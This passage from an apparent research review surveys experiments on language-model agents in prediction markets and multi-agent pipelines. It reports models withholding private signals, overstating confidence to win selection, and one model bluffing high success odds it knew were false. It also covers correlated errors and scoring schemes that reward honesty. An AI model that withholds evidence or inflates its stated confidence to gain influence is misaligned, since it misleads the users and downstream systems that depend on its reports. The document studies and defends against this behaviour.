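| Structure | Final price within 0.1 of the truth, January | Same, April | Final price more than 0.9 from the truth, January | Same, April |
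|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

In the very hard structure, the frontier models were confidently wrong less often, but they weren't right more often. About two-thirds of their markets ended within 0.1 of 0.50, compared with 37.6% in January. This makes the price safer to act on, but it still doesn't reflect the evidence the traders held. The perfect score in the medium structure is less impressive than it looks because the last trader to move knows the answer from the start.

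Each structure also had only one set of true facts, so a team that tends to push prices up will look good in the hard structure, where the answer is yes, and bad in the very hard one, where it is no. The weakest teams' prices drifted up towards 0.75 in both.

The average trader in January lost £46 per market, but would have earned £25 with perfect reasoning. The total payment depends only on the first and last prices, so on average the final price scored worse than the arbitrary starting price. Most of the loss came from a minority of markets that ended near certainty on the wrong answer. More capable teams had fewer such markets, but the typical market was about as accurate whichever team traded in it.

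Newer models may do better, but the closest later study tests something different. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, gave private signals to copies of Claude Opus 4.8, which bet into a common pool that the winners divided. The copies' earnings differed closely in line with how much they knew. In one test, two signals were worthless separately but settled the answer together, and a copy that saw both got about 90% of the possible gain from combining them. These copies saw the evidence directly, whereas Galanis's traders had to infer it from prices. Together, the studies suggest that models find it harder to infer evidence from other traders' moves than to combine evidence they can see, although the two studies used different models and payments.

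### Two null results with two explanations

Neither the strategic prompt nor public comments had a detectable effect on accuracy. The experiment could have detected a change of about 0.8 from comments in the average logarithmic error, which was 5.2. For the strategic prompt, it could have detected an improvement in the typical market from 0.50 to about 0.72 in the very hard structure, but in the hard structure it might have missed even an improvement to perfect accuracy.

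Fully rational traders would produce these null results, and so would traders that ignored the strategic instruction or couldn't act on it. Galanis examined the messages to tell these explanations apart.

### What the models told each other

Galanis compared public comments with private notes in three ways, including overlap in vocabulary and difference in length. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, and the private notes were longer on average in 99% of markets. Galanis calls this difference in length information hoarding, and the finding that agents hoard information in 99% of markets is based on it.

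A private note that is longer than the public comment is weak evidence of concealment. A model can disclose its signal in a five-word comment, and its private note may be longer because it contains arithmetic. The prompt also encouraged a difference, since it included instructions to write a private explanation and a public one "that you want everyone to know".

For the third, more direct measure, Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the trading models, judged whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, left it out or stated the opposite. Galanis then estimated how each treatment moved comments along this scale from truth to withholding to lying. The estimates do not separate withholding from lying, so a rise in "deception" may mean only that more traders withheld their signals.

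The strategic prompt had almost no effect on this scale, but a different change to the prompt had a large effect. In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders what the first wave had found, including that public comments don't affect accuracy. The odds of a more concealing comment rose by a factor of about 2.4, and the difference in length grew by 15 words. The traders may simply have concluded that comments were pointless.

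### Honesty in rounds 3, 6 and 9

Comments became more candid in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which are the last rounds of the three market lengths. The same pattern appears in markets that the traders knew would last nine rounds, so it probably doesn't come only from a plan to conceal evidence while it is still valuable and reveal it at the end. The last column below converts Galanis's estimates for those markets into odds.

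| Round | Trader | Turns it has left afterwards | Odds of a more concealing comment, relative to round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.62 |

Trader 3 was most candid in rounds 3 and 6, when it still had turns to come, and traders 1 and 2 hardly changed on their last turns. A trader protecting its evidence would have stayed guarded through round 6, because it could safely be candid only in rounds 7, 8 and 9. Galanis concludes that the traders were not reasoning backwards from the end of the market.

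The last turns of traders 1 and 2 are the weaker evidence for this argument. A trader that has finished trading neither gains nor loses by revealing its signal, so staying silent is also consistent with self-interest. Trader 3's candour in rounds 3 and 6 is harder to explain as planning, because trader 3 reveals evidence it could still use.

Rounds 3, 6 and 9 are also always trader 3's turns. Galanis acknowledges that the models may have reacted to the round numbers or to going third, and that the data can't fully separate the two. The medium structure may also contribute, since trader 3 knows the answer there and would naturally mention the fact that settles it. None of these explanations involves planning across rounds.

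### Applying the three-part test

Galanis's traders meet the first part of the test for strategic distortion, because they often left their signals out of their comments and so reported less information than they had. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether they meet the other two parts, which are that the distortion responds to payoffs and that it produces a gain through later models.

Market length gives the best test of whether payoffs affect concealment, because nobody in a three-round market has a second turn, so hiding a signal earns nothing. Yet after allowing for the round, comments were about as concealing in three-round markets as in longer ones, and telling traders to maximise their payoff over all rounds didn't change this. Extra text that left the payoffs alone did change the traders' comments, but changes in what concealment could earn had no detectable effect.

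No condition tested for a gain through later models by telling a trader that the others would ignore its comment, or by comparing its earnings with and without concealment. The evidence is therefore more consistent with a habit of leaving out private details than with strategic withholding. A habit may also be easier to fix, because a prompt that asks each trader to state its signal might be enough, whereas a trader with a motive to conceal could refuse or lie.

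A six-round market that Galanis prints in detail, with the easy structure and the strategic prompt, shows how easily a mistake can look like a bluff. Trader 1 wrote privately that it believed the probability was 0.75, then bought enough shares to push the price from 0.50 to about 0.995. In its note, it observed that the other traders might update their beliefs when they saw the price move. In its public comment, it said that the probability was well above 0.50 but didn't mention country A. Traders 2 and 3 then bought yes shares at £1.00 each.

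An arithmetic error explains the trader's exaggerated price without any plan to mislead, although its remark about influencing others makes the price look like strategic distortion. The trader believed the probability was 0.75 but reported 0.995, and in its note it wrongly described 0.995 as "still below my true belief". Given its belief, it could expect to lose £65 on the purchase, whereas it could have expected to earn £13 by stopping at 0.75. By round 4 it was questioning whether the others had good signals or had simply followed its own large purchase.

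### Tests with better controls

A simulator with access to the truth can measure withholding without a judge. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which two traders receive private signals that are right 70% of the time. Each trader decides whether to share its signal with the other, then reports its position to a manager that can't check it. Llama-3.3-70B plays every role. In one version, budgets depend on what the traders actually did, so a false report gains nothing. In the other, the manager divides the capital based on their reports.

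Traders misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions when lying couldn't benefit them and in 4 of 1,200 when it might. Strategic traders would lie more when it might benefit them, but Zhang and colleagues consider these cases too few to show much about incentives. Traders also rarely withheld signals that would have helped the firm. In the version where lying couldn't benefit them, the withholding rate rose from 1.7% to 6.1% when the head of the firm applied competitive pressure. In the other version, it was 3.3% without pressure and 4.1% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. These rates are far below 99% mainly because they measure something different.

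An experimenter can also test whether a trader is reacting to others or following a fixed rule by copying a running market and changing one thing in the copy. Tran and Yu (2026) used this method to study collusion in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They forced one agent to depart from its usual behaviour in one copy, kept the random seeds the same in both, and compared how its rival responded. In one trading market, instances of a small Qwen model that had trained against each other earned about as much as a cartel would. But the rival did not react to a forced departure, and the model traded the same way when it was alone, so its profits came from a fixed rule.

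Tran and Yu also found that most agents that wrote about starting price wars never started one, which is a reason not to treat a private note as proof of a plan. The same method would suit Galanis's markets. Running two copies of a market that differ only in whether trader 1 has another turn would show whether its silence depends on that turn. In other copies, researchers could replace trader 1's comment with a candid one and measure how much trader 1 loses.

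### Copies that make the same mistake

Traders can also fail together without concealing anything or copying each other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds under a logarithmic market scoring rule. Each copy saw the price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. A fixed formula then placed a bet whenever that confidence exceeded the chosen answer's price.

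The correlation between two honest copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean that they always failed on the same questions. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies cannot raise that number above 1/0.70, or 1.43. Consistent with this, markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy with no market.

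To find the cause, the researchers compared models before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one in each.

| Model | Error correlation, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56, 0.80 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47, 0.75 | 67.9%, 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18, 0.64 | 54.3%, 58.8% |

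The Tulu results are more convincing, because the Princeton model was close to guessing before the training. The training may have raised the correlation without creating new mistakes. Copies that guess at random on hard questions make different errors, so making a model more consistent raises the correlation by itself. Reducing the randomness of the sampling also raised it, from 0.54 to 0.85, with little change in accuracy. At 70B, preference training made each copy considerably better but made extra copies less useful.

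### Why shared error passes for agreement

Suppose two forecasters are each right 70% of the time and give the same answer. If their errors are independent, the answer is right with probability 0.845, as in the ship-date example. If their errors have a correlation of 0.70, the probability is only 0.73, so the second forecaster adds very little. An answer shared by ten independent forecasters is almost certainly right, but with the same 0.70 correlation the probability is only about 0.78 under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated votes.

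The transcript looks the same in both cases, so a later model can easily count one mistake several times, even if every answer is honest. In the markets run by Begin and colleagues, the copies usually stated confidences between 0.9 and 1.0, so each could push the price up because of the same misconception.

The models' errors are correlated even without herding, so hiding the earlier answers would not remove the correlation. When copies of Llama answered separately, with no price to follow, their errors still had a correlation of 0.59. Close agreement also does not show that traders are coordinating. In some markets, saboteurs were instructed to bet against the truth, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.34, about half that of the honest traders.

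Using models from different companies helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Across four families of small models, the correlation was 0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Part of that correlation comes from the measure, which subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. If two forecasters answered 0.50 to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no misconception.

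Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73% with the roles and 70% without, a difference within the margin of error. *The Market Is the Reward*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that markets count agreement among copies of one agent as a single source. A count of one would be close to the value of 1.4 measured for these Llama copies.

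The experiments give better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. The controlled comparisons used older open models with at most 70B parameters, and models' errors are probably more alike on a test of common misconceptions than on ordinary forecasting questions. Because a fixed formula set each bet, the traders also couldn't bet strategically. These markets therefore show how honest reports can mislead a later model, but not whether models would exploit that.

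## Experiments: models that gain influence by overstating confidence

Some workflows collect contributions from several models and forward only a few. For instance, a coordinator may ask each model how confident it is and pass on the two most confident contributions. A model whose goal is to influence the result then has an incentive to overstate its confidence. Galanis's traders hardly responded to incentives that took several rounds of planning to exploit, but a model can exploit this one just by reporting a higher number.

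### Why a cutoff defeats a proper score

Suppose a model believes with probability 0.50 that the document it found is relevant. The coordinator will forward only the document with the highest reported confidence, and the best rival has honestly reported 0.60. The model's reward is its Brier score weighted by η, plus a benefit b if the coordinator selects its document.

Misreporting by d raises the expected Brier penalty by d², so it costs the model ηd². If the overstatement carries the model over the cutoff, it gains b. As Zhou and colleagues show, the overstatement pays whenever

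b > ηd².

With b = 0.05 and η = 1, reporting 0.61 brings a penalty of 0.0121 and a benefit of 0.05. The model would gain from any successful overstatement smaller than √0.05, or about 0.224. Halving this range requires four times the weight on the score. No finite weight eliminates it, because any successful overstatement brings the full benefit, while the penalty for a very small one is close to zero.

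However, the harm is limited in the same way. Here the coordinator forwards a document with a 50% chance of being relevant instead of one with a 60% chance, and with these payoffs it can never lose more than 0.224. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, made the general point that a decision maker is nearly indifferent near the boundary between two decisions, so lies that benefit an expert only there do the decision maker little harm. The threshold result matters most when the benefit of selection is large compared with the score. In the main experiments by Zhou and colleagues, b and η are both 1, so any overstatement that wins selection leaves the model better off.

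### What models report when selection pays

Zhou and colleagues gave 200 web-search queries to six agents, two each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A coordinator selected two agents per query based on their stated confidence. The researchers recorded and froze each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, so that an agent could not justify a higher number by finding a better document. They then asked the same model for a final confidence under three conditions: no mention of a payoff, a reward for selection only, and a reward for selection plus a Brier score.

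When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher than in the neutral condition. Among agents whose initial confidence was below the cutoff, 95.8% reported a number above it. Adding the Brier score to the reward reduced the increase to 0.070 and the share of agents crossing the cutoff to 51.6%.

Even in the neutral condition, the second answer differed from the frozen one by 0.185 on average, although no agent below the cutoff crossed it. Under the Brier score, the average difference was only slightly larger, at 0.225. The evidence of distortion under the Brier score therefore comes from the direction of the changes, not their size.

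Under the Brier score, a self-interested agent would still have crossed the cutoff if its rivals' reports stayed the same, but it should have stopped just above it. About half the agents stayed below, so they were more honest than their payoffs warranted. They may have miscalculated those payoffs, or being told about an accuracy score may have prompted them to be accurate. In a second experiment, a tool showed each model the expected payoff of every report it could make, and 75.3% crossed under the Brier score. That fits the miscalculation explanation, but the models in this experiment also saw their rivals' reports.

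Better calibration doesn't remove the incentive to distort. DeepSeek's initial confidences were the most accurate, with a Brier loss of 0.138. Both Qwen models had losses above 0.5, which is worse than answering 0.50 every time. But when a program chose the report with the highest reward for each agent under the Brier score, the distortion averaged 0.67 for DeepSeek and about 0.20 for the Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean DeepSeek is more strategic, because the distortion depends partly on how far an agent's belief lies from the cutoff.

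Confidence can also rise when nothing rewards it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' stated confidence rose during discussion by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 points when it was wrong. Rising confidence along a chain is therefore weak evidence that a model is seeking influence, unless someone has measured how much confidence rises when no model is doing so.

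### Removing the reward for overstatement

Boutilier's remedy is to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision and then apply a proper score. In his example, a mayor asks for a rain forecast before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor deducts the value of that booking from the forecaster's pay, the forecaster has only the score left to maximise. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring. In the document example, the platform deducts 0.05 if it selects the model, so the model loses 0.0121 by reporting 0.61.

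Their own mechanism, audited pivot scoring, has four parts:

1. The platform deducts the benefit of selection, as Boutilier proposed.
2. It audits each contribution with a probability fixed before the reports arrive, and credits a selected model if its contribution proves relevant. It also audits contributions it did not select, since a model could otherwise escape scoring by reporting a low number. Payments that depend on an audit are divided by the audit probability, which keeps their average the same.
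3. It charges a selected model for the value, according to the other models' reports, that its selection takes from them.
4. It adds a proper score.

Suppose the model in the example reports 0.61. On average it receives a credit of 0.50 for its own document and a charge of 0.60 for displacing its rival's, so it loses 0.10 in addition to the 0.0121 from the score. If it believed 0.70 instead, being selected on an honest report would gain it 0.10. Together, the credit and the charge make selection beneficial to a model only when its contribution is the better one. But if it believed 0.70, they would reward reports of 0.61 and 0.99 equally, and the proper score makes 0.70 the best report.

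In this example, a model whose belief is d below the cutoff loses about d² by telling the smallest successful lie under the compensated score, and about d + d² under audited pivot scoring. Close to the cutoff, d² is much smaller than d, so the loss under audited pivot scoring is many times larger.

In theory, both schemes make honesty the single best report. The models that could see the payoff of every report came close to it under both:

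| | Brier score only | Compensated score | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from frozen confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as the frozen confidences give | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports with the highest expected payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

The simpler scheme reproduced the reference selection 7 percentage points more often than audited pivot scoring (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). Models also chose the report with the highest payoff more often under the simpler scheme, so its payoffs may be easier to act on. Audited pivot scoring had slightly fewer crossings and a slightly lower Brier loss (0.403 against 0.412).

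These results show that models can usually pick the report with the highest payoff from a table. Working out from a description of the rules that honesty is the best strategy is harder, and models may not do it reliably. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language models report preferences to mechanisms that match participants with jobs or school places. The models were truthful more often than people in comparable experiments, but a mechanism under which honesty is always optimal did not always produce more truthful reports than one without that guarantee.

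The extra terms in audited pivot scoring help most when agents choose imperfectly. Zhou and colleagues had a program choose reports using payoff estimates with random errors (standard deviation 0.05). The errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under the compensated score and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Giving the compensated score eight times the weight made it about as reliable as audited pivot scoring, but also multiplied the score payments by eight and the variance that auditing adds to them by 64.

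### If the benefit is mispriced

Both schemes assume that the platform knows what selection is worth to the model. Suppose selection is worth 1 and the platform deducts 0.95. The remaining 0.05 equals the benefit in the first example, so under the compensated score a model within 0.224 of the cutoff gains from lying. Under audited pivot scoring, it gains only within about 0.048 of the cutoff. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a 5% error in the platform's estimate of the benefit cut the share of matching selections from 100% to 46.5% with audited pivot scoring and to about 15% with the compensated score.

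Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows each relevant benefit to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. This bound is reassuring if the benefit is a fee or a usage quota that the platform sets, but if it is a preference for being selected that the model acquired in training, nobody may know how to quantify it.

Zhou and colleagues also assume that each model cares only about its average payment in the current round, that models don't collude, and that the contributions are fixed before anyone reports. Because of the last assumption, their analysis doesn't cover a model that writes a more persuasive document instead of stating a higher number. Auditing only one contribution in ten made payments in the web-search task vary about 15 times as much as with full auditing, and left more than half of the rounds with no audit.

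Compensation is harder to apply to a chain that revises one estimate. Boutilier points out that a later expert may change the decision for which an earlier one was compensated, which can give the earlier expert a new reason to misreport. Making participation worthwhile for every expert also generally requires a subsidy that grows with the number of experts, which an ordinary market scoring rule avoids.

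Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, propose that a platform can also tolerate the overstatement and raise its approval threshold to allow for it. Suppose the platform should approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the model in units of Brier score. If the threshold is 0.40, any model whose estimate is above 0.10 will report at least 0.40. If the threshold is 0.70, a model whose estimate is exactly 0.40 would lose 0.3², or 0.09, by reporting 0.70, which cancels the value of approval. Models with higher estimates report 0.70 or more and models with lower estimates don't overstate, so the platform approves exactly the right actions. But every estimate between 0.40 and 0.70 is reported as 0.70, and a downstream model that needs the actual probability can't recover it. The method also fails if approval is worth more than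 0.36, because some models with estimates below 0.40 would then gain even by reporting certainty.

### When a model has a reputation to protect

A reader that remembers past failures might discourage overstatement without payments. Arghal and colleagues study this in a game with two rounds. In each round, an AI agent learns whether its chance of completing a task is 85% or 15% and reports one of these numbers to a user. The user can do the task herself, for a net gain of 0.50, or delegate it for a fee of 0.10 and gain 1 if the agent succeeds. Delegating is better for her if she thinks the chance of success exceeds 60%. The agent's payoff consists only of the fees.

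The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is skilled enough to find most tasks easy. She has to delegate a task to see whether the agent succeeds. If she believed every high report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, and the agent could bluff without penalty. Honest reporting by strategic agents therefore can't be an equilibrium. If she expects some bluffing, a failure makes her doubt the agent's honesty, so a strategic agent has to weigh the current fee against future fees.

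Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's role and told it that it was strategic and able. They combined five levels of the user's belief in the model's honesty with five levels of her belief in its ability. At each of the 25 belief states, they varied the weight on the current round's fee. The table shows how often the model reported an 85% chance when it had information that the true chance was 15%.

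| Weight on the current round | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure (7 states): model | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A failure destroys trust (9 states): model | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Equilibrium | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Too little trust to begin with (9 states): model | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Theory predicts that the model will always bluff at the highest weight in both groups of trusted states, but it did so only 71.6% of the time across the two groups. Theory also predicts constant bluffing at the lower weights in the states where trust survives a failure, and including those cases lowers the rate to about 65%.

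The model's payoff estimates explain much of its restraint. Before each report, it estimated what either report would earn it in each round. When its totals for the two reports differed, it chose the higher one 95% of the time. But where a high report was certain to lead to delegation, it put the chance at only 68% on average. In the states where trust survives a failure, it estimated that it would earn less than half of a second-round fee that was guaranteed. A model that predicted its reader better might therefore bluff more. But the estimates came in the same response as the report, so the model may have fitted them to a choice it was already going to make.

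The overall rate of bluffing also varied with the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions. It was lowest with the version in the table, which required the payoff estimates.

On real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being right, the effect on stated confidence was much smaller. Average confidence was 0.822 when the researchers asked plainly and 0.858 in the game. The model's overconfidence doubled, but more because accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.5% than because confidence rose. The researchers could not identify why accuracy fell. The reports also became less informative, as the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.285 to 0.139, and 56% of reports in the game were exactly 1.

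### From a user to a downstream model

The "user" in these experiments was a formula that applies Bayes' rule, so the results don't depend on human psychology. The incentive and the loss of information would be the same if a downstream model decided whether to use a contribution or redo the work. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegation because of the measured bluffing. A user who knew the model's reporting habits could recover only 29% of that loss, because easy and hard tasks so often produce the same report.

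Reputation may transfer less well, because a downstream model can't punish a failure if it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones or never learns whether a contribution was correct. The agent is then always in the same position as in the last round of the game, where a strategic agent always gives a high report if that is the only way to win the fee.

Remembering a peer's past performance may not protect a model from overstated confidence either. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models chose between two peers for 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept to it, even when it was the worse one. If a model chooses this way, a peer that overstates its confidence early could keep its influence for a long time, and later failures would do little to reduce it.

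### Applying the three-part test

Both studies found a gap between what models reported and what they believed, which is the first part of the test for strategic distortion. The evidence is clearest in the two-round game, because Arghal and colleagues supplied the true probability.

The second part, a response to payoffs, is clear in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where the same model with the same evidence raised its confidence when it was rewarded for being selected, and raised it less when it was also rewarded for accuracy. The response is weaker in the game, where the model bluffed 61% of the time in the states with enough trust to make reports matter in equilibrium, but also 47% of the time in the other nine. Some of the bluffing in those nine states may be habit, but not all of it was clearly pointless, because the model bluffed rarely enough that a user who knew its reporting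 policy would still have delegated in half of those cases.

Neither study fully establishes the third part, that a model gains from how later models respond. The coordinator in the selection experiment only ranks numbers, so a model could have raised its confidence without considering any reader. In the game, the model bluffed more in states where it expected the user to delegate (correlation 0.63), which suggests that it took her response into account. Neither study checked whether the overstatement stops when the model knows that the reader will ignore its number.

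### Incentives that nobody states

In both studies, the prompt described the payoff. Arghal and colleagues also told the model that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The results therefore show what models do when they are told about an incentive. A company would create similar conditions if it asked a model to get its contribution selected and told it that the most confident contribution wins.

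A workflow can also select by confidence without telling the models. Models would then overstate their confidence to gain influence only if training had taught them to, for example by rewarding models whose contributions were selected. Neither study trained a model that way, so it is still unknown whether deployed models respond to incentives they aren't told about. Zhou and colleagues' neutral repeat would not settle the question, because a model that had learned to overstate its confidence everywhere would also do so in the neutral condition. A better test would train one copy of a model in a workflow that selects by stated confidence and another in one that selects at random, then compare what they report on the same evidence.

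## Experiments: how a distorted estimate travels down a chain

A model that distorts an estimate to influence the final decision gains only from the part of the distortion that later models leave in place. Suppose it exaggerates by d, which adds a penalty of d² to its Brier score, and a fraction r of the exaggeration reaches the end of the chain. If the model values each unit of change in the final estimate at v, its net gain is vrd − d². This is largest when d = vr/2, where it equals v²r²/4. Halving r therefore halves the best exaggeration and cuts the net gain by three-quarters, but some exaggeration is still worthwhile. If there is no penalty, the model can make up for a smaller r by exaggerating more, until its estimate reaches the end of the scale.

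Several experiments with language models have measured how much of a distortion survives as an estimate passes down a chain. None of them rewarded a model for misleading the others, so they show how a distorted estimate travels, whatever caused the distortion.

### Ten comments and three models

The most direct measurement comes from the recall experiment by Hsu and colleagues, which covered 32 officials (31 legislators and one mayor) who faced recall votes in Taiwan in 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stated their stance on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −1 (strongly oppose the recall) to +1 (strongly support it). Every model read the same official evidence: Wikipedia background and posts from the officials' Facebook pages. The experiment used nine three-model chains. Six covered every possible order of the three models, and each of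 the other three used a single model in every position.

The distortion came from ten real comments on the social network Threads, chosen because they leaned heavily towards recall. Each chain judged each case with no comments, with the comments shown only to the first model, and with the comments shown to all three models.

Hsu and colleagues compared each stance with the one the same model gave on the same case, in the same position of the same chain, when no model saw the comments. Subtracting the second stance from the first removes the models' ordinary leanings and leaves the effect of the comments. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because the models already disagreed without the comments. GPT-4.1 averaged −0.36 and Gemini −0.06, so the stance could move at a hand-off even if no model had seen a comment.

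| Comments shown to the first model only | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-recall comments | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 |
| Anti-recall comments | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 |

The pro-recall comments moved the first model's rating by about half a step on the seven-point scale and the third's by about a quarter of a step, a 54% drop over two hand-offs. If a strategic exaggeration shrank by the same proportion, the best exaggeration would be a little under half as large as in a chain with no revision, and the gain from it would be about a fifth as large.

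When all three models saw the comments, the second and third ended 0.032 further towards recall than when only the first saw them. Which model read the comments first mattered more, with Claude moving by 0.28, GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini by 0.07. The order of the models did not detectably change how much of the shift survived, although 32 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Why later models moved back

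*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that if no agent adds evidence, the bias in a yes-or-no signal shrinks by a constant factor at each unreliable hand-off, so the signal fades towards carrying no information.

A later model can also weigh the message against its own reading of the evidence, in which case its stance returns towards that reading, which may be far from neutral. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models this as two pulls, one towards what the neighbouring models say and one towards the model's own prior view. A simple version for a chain is

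new stance = (1 − w) × stance received + w × own reading,

where w is the weight the model gives its own reading.

The recall chains fit this picture better than they fit a signal that fades. Hsu and colleagues examined the 576 hand-offs in chains where only the first model saw the comments. In 366 of them, the receiver was given a stance that differed from its own, which it had formed on the official evidence alone. The receiver changed the stance it was given 42% of the time, and on average it moved 24% of the way back to its own. If each receiver gave its own stance a weight of one quarter, 75% of a shift would survive each hand-off. The measured figures were 61% at the first hand-off and 74% at the second, a reasonable match for such a crude rule.

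If each later model also preserved 75% of the shift, eight more hand-offs would bring it below 0.01. But three models are too few to show whether the shift would keep falling or level off. Hsu and colleagues also did not test whether receivers were returning to their reading of the particular case or to their usual stance on recalls.

The prompt may also explain some of the movement. It presented the earlier judgment as "for reference only" and included an instruction for the receiver to form its own judgment from the evidence. Every version of the experiment included this instruction. A chain whose prompts present the earlier estimate as a starting point might preserve more of the shift.

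Receivers were less independent when the sender was a copy of themselves. They repeated its stance exactly in 76% of the hand-offs where the two differed, compared with 53% when the sender was a different model. The stances were about equally far apart in both cases. The prompt didn't say which model had written the message, so the receivers were presumably reacting to its content. They may have found reasoning like their own more convincing.

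A model without evidence of its own has no basis for correcting an error it receives. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had copies of a small Qwen model pass along a brief containing twelve facts, with each copy seeing only the previous message. After the third hand-off, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one. The wrong name survived three more hand-offs in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. The correct name survived about as often in chains without the replacement, so the models passed on the wrong name about as reliably as the correct one.

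Models may also fail to get evidence they aren't given. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) analysed logs of agent teams and found that no agent ever went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The recall experiment avoided this problem by putting all the official evidence in every prompt, which probably made correction more likely.

### A number without its reasons

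In the main experiment, each model passed on its numerical stance and confidence, along with a written reason. Hsu and colleagues also ran chains that passed on only the numbers or only the reason. They had no comment-free runs of these versions for comparison, so they measured drift, the distance between a later model's stance and the stance it gave based on the official evidence alone.

| What the next model received | Average drift of the second and third models |
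|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | 0.097 |
| Reason only | 0.067 |
| Stance and confidence only | 0.021 |

For the full message, the matched comparison gives an average shift of 0.091 over the same two positions. Ordinary relaying therefore accounts for only about 0.006 of the drift, so drift is a fair substitute for the matched comparison in this format. It's an assumption that the same holds for the other two formats.

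The models had good grounds to discount a number sent without a reason. A receiver that has read the same official evidence as its predecessor learns little from the predecessor's different conclusion alone, while a reason might point to something the receiver overlooked. But a written reason can also state the conclusion in words, so the reason-only version doesn't isolate the effect of argument.

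Other experiments suggest that a message's reasoning and its conclusion both influence the model that receives it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in debates between copies of a model and found that the reasoning generally had more influence, although the balance depended on the model. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed a message's conclusion but not its reasoning, which significantly changed the receivers' answers in four of nine combinations of model and task.

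A strategic model in a chain like the recall one would therefore gain more by slanting its reason than by inflating its number. In the ship-date chain, however, the third model can't see the test results and knows about them only through the second model's number. It might rely on a bare 0.95 much more than the recall models relied on a bare stance, but the recall experiment didn't test private evidence.

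### When the first decision passes through unchanged

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, report almost no correction. One language model acted in turn as consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager to assess 5,760 invented loan applications, which covered every combination of a fixed list of incomes, credit scores, loan sizes and personal characteristics. The prompts gave each role its own priorities and told the model to rely on the application. In each role, the model read the application and everything written in the earlier roles, then approved or denied the loan and gave its confidence, a short reason and, for approvals, an interest rate.

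With models of at least 70 billion parameters, the roles agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. A model with 3 billion parameters agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models are less likely to change the first decision.

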